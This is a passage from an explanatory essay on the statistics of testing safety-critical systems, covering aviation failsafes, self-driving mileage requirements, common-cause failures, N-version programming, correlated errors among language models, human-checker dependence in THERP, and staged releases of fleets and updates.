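| Lone pilot's diversion to Lisbon, in a simulator | Pilot overlooked a runway closure | None on duty | Explaining the plan to the captain |
| F-16 over Arizona | Pilot lost consciousness | Instructor's radio warning | Auto GCAS |
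| King Air in Colorado | Cabin lost pressure | None | Oxygen masks and Autoland |
| US Airways 1549 | Birds disabled both engines | Second engine | Crew, helped by stall protection |
| Qantas 72 | Sensor unit sent false readings | Software meant to reject them | Crew |
| 737 MAX, two crashes | Sensor gave a false reading | Crew, after MCAS acted wrongly | Nothing |
| Air France 447 | Ice blocked the speed sensors | Duplicate sensors, then the crew | Nothing |
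| United 232 | Engine broke apart | Three hydraulic systems | Crew, using the remaining engines |

Accident records leave out most of the errors that people or machines catch, so counting recorded cases would not show which make better failsafes.

In these cases, the failsafes that worked did not depend on what had failed. Auto GCAS worked in Arizona because it did not need a conscious pilot, and the crew of United 232 could still steer with the throttles because those did not need hydraulic pressure. But all three of Air France 447's speed sensors were vulnerable to the same ice, and MCAS had no independent reading to check its sensor against. Having pilots as backup did not solve either problem, because they had to understand a confusing situation within minutes or even seconds.

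Most automated failsafes in aircraft follow rules that engineers wrote, so their record does not directly show how learned systems would perform. When investigators found what was wrong with MCAS, Boeing could correct the rule. With a learned system, it is harder to show that retraining has fixed one mistake without causing another.

The record of Auto GCAS supports Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to surround learned software with simpler monitors. If learned software flew an aircraft, a separate system could still pull it up before it hit the ground. But that system would not detect that the software had chosen an airport with a closed runway.

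In 2023, as part of US Air Force testing, software trained by machine learning flew a modified F-16 in mock dogfights against a human pilot. Safety pilots on board could take over, but the US defence research agency DARPA says they did not need to during the dogfights. The flights show that such software can perform a difficult task in a real aircraft, but there were far too few to show how often a pilot would need to take over.

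## Rare failures, shared failures and what testing can show

A few safe test flights are weak evidence that an aircraft will stay safe for years, because even a dangerous aircraft works properly most of the time. Statisticians can calculate how long it must run without failure to provide strong evidence, but for the rarest failures this is longer than any test could last. Engineers therefore combine shorter tests with the assumption that separate safeguards fail independently, which is often wrong.

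### The rule of three

A machine that fails once in 1,000 cases has about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 cases without a failure. After 3,000 cases, the chance drops to about 5%. In general, if *p* is the failure rate, the chance of *n* cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

Rearranging this gives the 3/*n* limit from earlier examples, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 applies to 95% confidence. It becomes 4.6 for 99% confidence and 0.7 for 50% confidence, which the car industry sometimes accepts for components.

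*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars had a death rate no higher than this, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

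Stronger claims need much longer tests:

| What the company wants to show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries | Miles needed for reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

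The last row gives the company an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a 5% reduction in deaths would take 215 billion miles. Large differences take far fewer miles to detect, which is why Waymo can show a reduction in injuries but not yet in deaths. Its cars have driven about 271 million miles, but they have been in at least two fatal crashes, so the first row no longer applies. With two deaths, the company would need about 580 million miles to make the same claim.

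Schneier cited the 2016 paper in his post on driverless cars, and one commenter replied that large fleets would soon make a billion miles easy to collect. That is probably right, but most of those miles would be driven after the cars went on sale, and Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company could prove before then. They also considered their figures optimistic, because they treated the human death rate as exactly known and unchanging.

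No individual driver could pass such a test either. At 13,000 miles a year, it would take 21,000 years.

### A billion hours

The limit for aircraft is even lower, at about one catastrophic failure of each kind per billion flight hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. Engineers testing ten copies at once would wait an average of a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to see one failure.

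By the rule of three, showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours takes about 3 billion hours without a failure. Even 1,000 copies running constantly would need more than 300 years. Bloomfield and Rushby note that if a system has run for *n* hours without failing and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without failing is only about 50%.

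Testing is more practical for software that makes few decisions. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system making ten decisions a second would take over a million years to test to their target, while one making one decision a day would take 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. Software that reads mammograms is closer to the second kind, and Kelly and colleagues could run Google's program on more than 100,000 stored scans. But each test also needs a known right answer, and for those scans that meant waiting up to 39 months to learn which women had cancer.

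### What an update does to the count

Repairing a program creates a new program, so strictly speaking the count of failure-free hours starts again at zero. If a company has 1,000 robotaxis that each drive 50,000 miles a year, and it updates the software every month, each version drives only about 4.2 million miles. Even if nobody dies, by the rule of three the death rate for each version could still be as high as 72 per 100 million miles, 66 times the human rate.

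Ignoring all earlier miles is usually too strict, because a small repair may leave most of the program unchanged. Researchers have tried to give credit for earlier testing by using models that predict how much safer a program becomes as engineers remove its faults. Butler and Finelli applied one to a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. The model predicted that the program would need 23 repairs to meet the target for a 10-hour flight, but the last fault would appear so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

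For learned systems, it is harder to decide how much old evidence still counts, because retraining can cause new mistakes. A company could rerun its old tests on the new version, but they would not reveal a new mistake in a situation they don't cover.

### Multiplying small probabilities

Engineers who cannot observe a very rare failure usually calculate its probability from more common ones. Suppose a radiotherapy machine has two devices, or channels, that can each cut off the beam, and each fails once in every 10,000 times it is needed. If they fail independently, both fail together once in 100 million:

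1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000

This saves a lot of testing, because showing that one device meets its limit takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, while testing the pair directly would take 300 million. But the multiplication is only valid if one device's failure doesn't make the other's more likely. If 5% of each device's failures have a cause that also disables the other, such as a power surge, both will fail in about one of every 200,000 trials, which is 500 times the rate found by multiplying.

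| Share of failures with a common cause | Two devices both fail | Three devices all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 trillion |
| 0.1% | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 1% | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 5% | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 200,000 |

The table assumes that a common cause disables every device. Once such causes account for even 1% of failures, a third device adds almost no protection. Engineers would do better to look for what the devices share.

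It is reasonable to assume that some hardware parts fail independently. Butler and Finelli accept this for parts that wear out, provided that they have separate housings and power supplies and enough shielding from their surroundings. An earthquake can still shake every pump in a nuclear power station at once, so the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has published a method for analysing how likely several parts are to fail together. Software doesn't wear out, but two computers running the same faulty program on the same input will make the same mistake.

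Testing can't easily confirm that two safeguards are independent. Butler and Finelli give the example of programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Suppose they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, or 1,000 times as often. Engineers who tested them for a century would still have about a 92% chance of never seeing a joint failure.

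### Separately written programs

One possible solution is to have different teams write programs for the same task without consulting each other, and then compare the results. Swedish State Railways used two such programs near Gothenburg, and signals turned red if the programs disagreed. The method, called N-version programming, depends on the teams making different mistakes.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar signals whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each program passed 200 trial cases, the researchers ran all 27 programs on a million more and compared their results with those of a thoroughly tested reference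 program.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave correct results in more than 99% of cases. But in 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed together, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. In two of those cases, eight programs failed.

Students who had never met made the same mistakes. For example, some programs checked whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle between them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. The most experienced programmer in the group made some of the shared mistakes.

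Writing a second program still helped a great deal. According to the published failure counts, an average program failed in about 700 of the million cases, while an average pair failed together in about 13. A system that stopped safely whenever two programs disagreed would prevent about 98% of the average program's failures. But multiplying the individual failure rates would predict only 0.4 joint failures per million cases, so an engineer who relied on that figure would underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of about 36.

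Knight and Leveson warned that their results might not apply to other programs. The programs they tested were at most about 1,000 lines long, and most of the students who wrote them had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that the method might be less reliable than theory predicted, not that it was useless.

The main practical objection used to be the cost of writing everything several times. Language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions again. But if one model writes all the versions, they may share even more mistakes than the students' programs did.

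### AI models that make the same mistakes

A hospital could ask several AI models the same question and accept the majority's answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) tested this approach in law and found that the majority answer from 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

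If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made independent mistakes, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. The actual majority did worse, perhaps partly because weak models got the same vote as strong ones. But for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, so the group lacked a way to tell which models were right.

Models from different companies can also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two. They also found that more accurate models tended to make more similar errors. A hospital that replaced two mediocre models with two excellent ones would probably see fewer mistakes, but each model might catch a smaller share of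 the other's mistakes.

All these results come from tests with a fixed set of answers. Two models that guess wrongly on a question with three wrong options will agree a third of the time by chance, and more often if one wrong answer is especially plausible. Neither study measured how often models make the same dangerous mistake about a patient.

Buyers can measure how often two models make the same mistakes before relying on one to check the other. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases where at least one is wrong. If at least one model errs on 30 questions and both give the same wrong answer to eight of them, the score is 27%. A low score on realistic cases would be better evidence of a useful second opinion than the models coming from different companies.

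### The same test for people

Two people who check each other's work can also fail together. THERP, the method nuclear engineers use to estimate human error, has five levels of dependence between one person's mistake and the next person's failure to catch it. In the table, *N* is the second person's usual error rate, and both people have an error rate of 1%.

| Dependence | Chance that the checker fails after the first person errs | Result when *N* is 1% | Errors that get past both |
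|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 6% | 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 15% | 1 in 660 |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | 50.5% | 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 in 100 |

Even with low dependence, the pair is about six times as likely to fail as simple multiplication implies. In the formula, 5% of the first person's errors are certain to get past the checker, just as 5% of failures disabled both devices in the radiotherapy example. Under high dependence, adding a checker only halves the number of errors.

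The percentages in these formulas began as assumptions without experimental support. Yang and Park tried to improve them in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*. Some analysts also set a minimum probability for a series of human errors, because multiplying several small numbers can produce an implausibly low result.

The German screening study allows a rough check of the formulas. The second doctor also missed about 37% of the tumours that the first one missed. Given the doctors' average error rate of 23.5%, that is close to the 34% THERP predicts under moderate dependence and well below the 62% it predicts under high dependence. The doctors read the scans separately, so the overlap probably came from tumours that were hard for anyone to see and from similarities in how doctors learn to read scans.

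People share training and habits, so a second person is not necessarily a more independent check than a second machine. Knight and Leveson's experiment supports this, since human programmers made the shared mistakes in its software. On average, a program in that experiment failed on only about 2% of the cases where another had failed, a lower rate than THERP assumes for two people with low dependence. The tasks were too different for a fair comparison, but the result shows that separately built machines can be fairly independent.

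### Thousands of identical copies

Suppose 10,000 robotaxis run the same software, and each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of breaking down on any given day. If they break down independently, about one does so each day. But if every breakdown comes from a fault they all share, all 10,000 stop together about once every 27 years, and none break down in between.

The average number of breakdowns is the same whether the cars fail independently or all at once. People who care only about results may still prefer independent breakdowns, because a city can tow one car a day but could not get its ambulances past 10,000 stranded cars.

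Shared faults also make a fleet's safety record less informative. In 20 years, the 10,000 cars would have driven on 73 million car-days. If none of them broke down, the rule of three would suggest a rate below one per 24 million car-days. But the rule only works if each case is a separate test. If the cars could only fail together, the company would have observed only about 7,300 separate days, and there is a 48% chance that no breakdown would have occurred in that time. Counting every car separately is fair for faults that depend on a particular junction or cyclist, but not for faults that depend on a date, a map update or a network failure.

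One reply is that a company can repair the whole fleet at once. Suppose a million cars each drive 13,000 miles a year, and a newly introduced fault kills someone every 100 million miles. Without a repair, the fault would kill 130 people a year, with the first death after about three days on average. If engineers found the cause and repaired every car a month after that death, about 11 more people would die before the repair.

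Bloomfield and Rushby describe a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet much safer in the long run, even if the fleet keeps operating after a failure and some repairs are imperfect. They point out that airlines and aircraft manufacturers have to report incidents promptly, and that the FAA can order repairs or ground the fleet.

The advantage depends on someone noticing the fault. A fatal crash is noticed immediately, but a clinic may not discover that its software missed a tumour until years later, when the patient becomes ill. By then, the same fault could have affected thousands of others.

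### Releasing machines in stages

If nobody can prove a machine safe in advance, a regulator can let a few copies operate first and allow more as evidence accumulates. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies for self-driving cars, with developers, insurers, government and consumers sharing the liability. They also wanted regulators to review the rules on a schedule and change them as more became known.

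A small first stage limits the harm even when it provides little evidence about deaths. Suppose a company's cars are five times as deadly as human drivers and nobody knows it. In a pilot of 10 million miles, they would cause about 0.5 deaths on average. A million of these cars, each driving 13,000 miles a year, would cause about 700 deaths a year. If the cars also injured people five times as often, the pilot would produce about 39 reported injuries instead of the eight expected with human drivers, which would be a clear warning.

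Bloomfield and Rushby explain how small stages can eventually support a very demanding claim. They assume engineers have examined a system's design and are 95% confident that it contains no faults. In that case, *n* hours without a failure support a prediction of about 10*n* more. A 10,000-hour test would then be enough for the first 100,000 hours of service, which might take a small fleet a year. Those hours would support a million more, and five such steps would lead from 10,000 hours to a billion.

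Bloomfield and Rushby report that Koopman objects to this method when it relies only on tests and accumulating experience. He accepts it if there are good reasons for confidence at the start, but points out that the first users face a higher risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that this is ethical as long as the risk is tolerable at every stage.

For learned systems, the 95% confidence is the hardest part to obtain. It has to come from understanding how the system works, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning at present. Without that confidence, a failure-free record gives only an even chance of another failure-free period of the same length, so regulators would have to expand the fleet more slowly or require conventional safeguards around the learned part. They would also have to keep monitoring later stages, because a pilot of 10 million miles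 is unlikely to reveal a fault that kills once in 100 million miles.

Companies can release updates in stages too. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers worldwide, and Bloomfield and Rushby cite it as a reason to treat the distribution of updates as a hazard in its own right. Sending an update to 1% of a fleet first would delay a useful repair for the other 99%, but it would keep a bad one from reaching every car on the same day.
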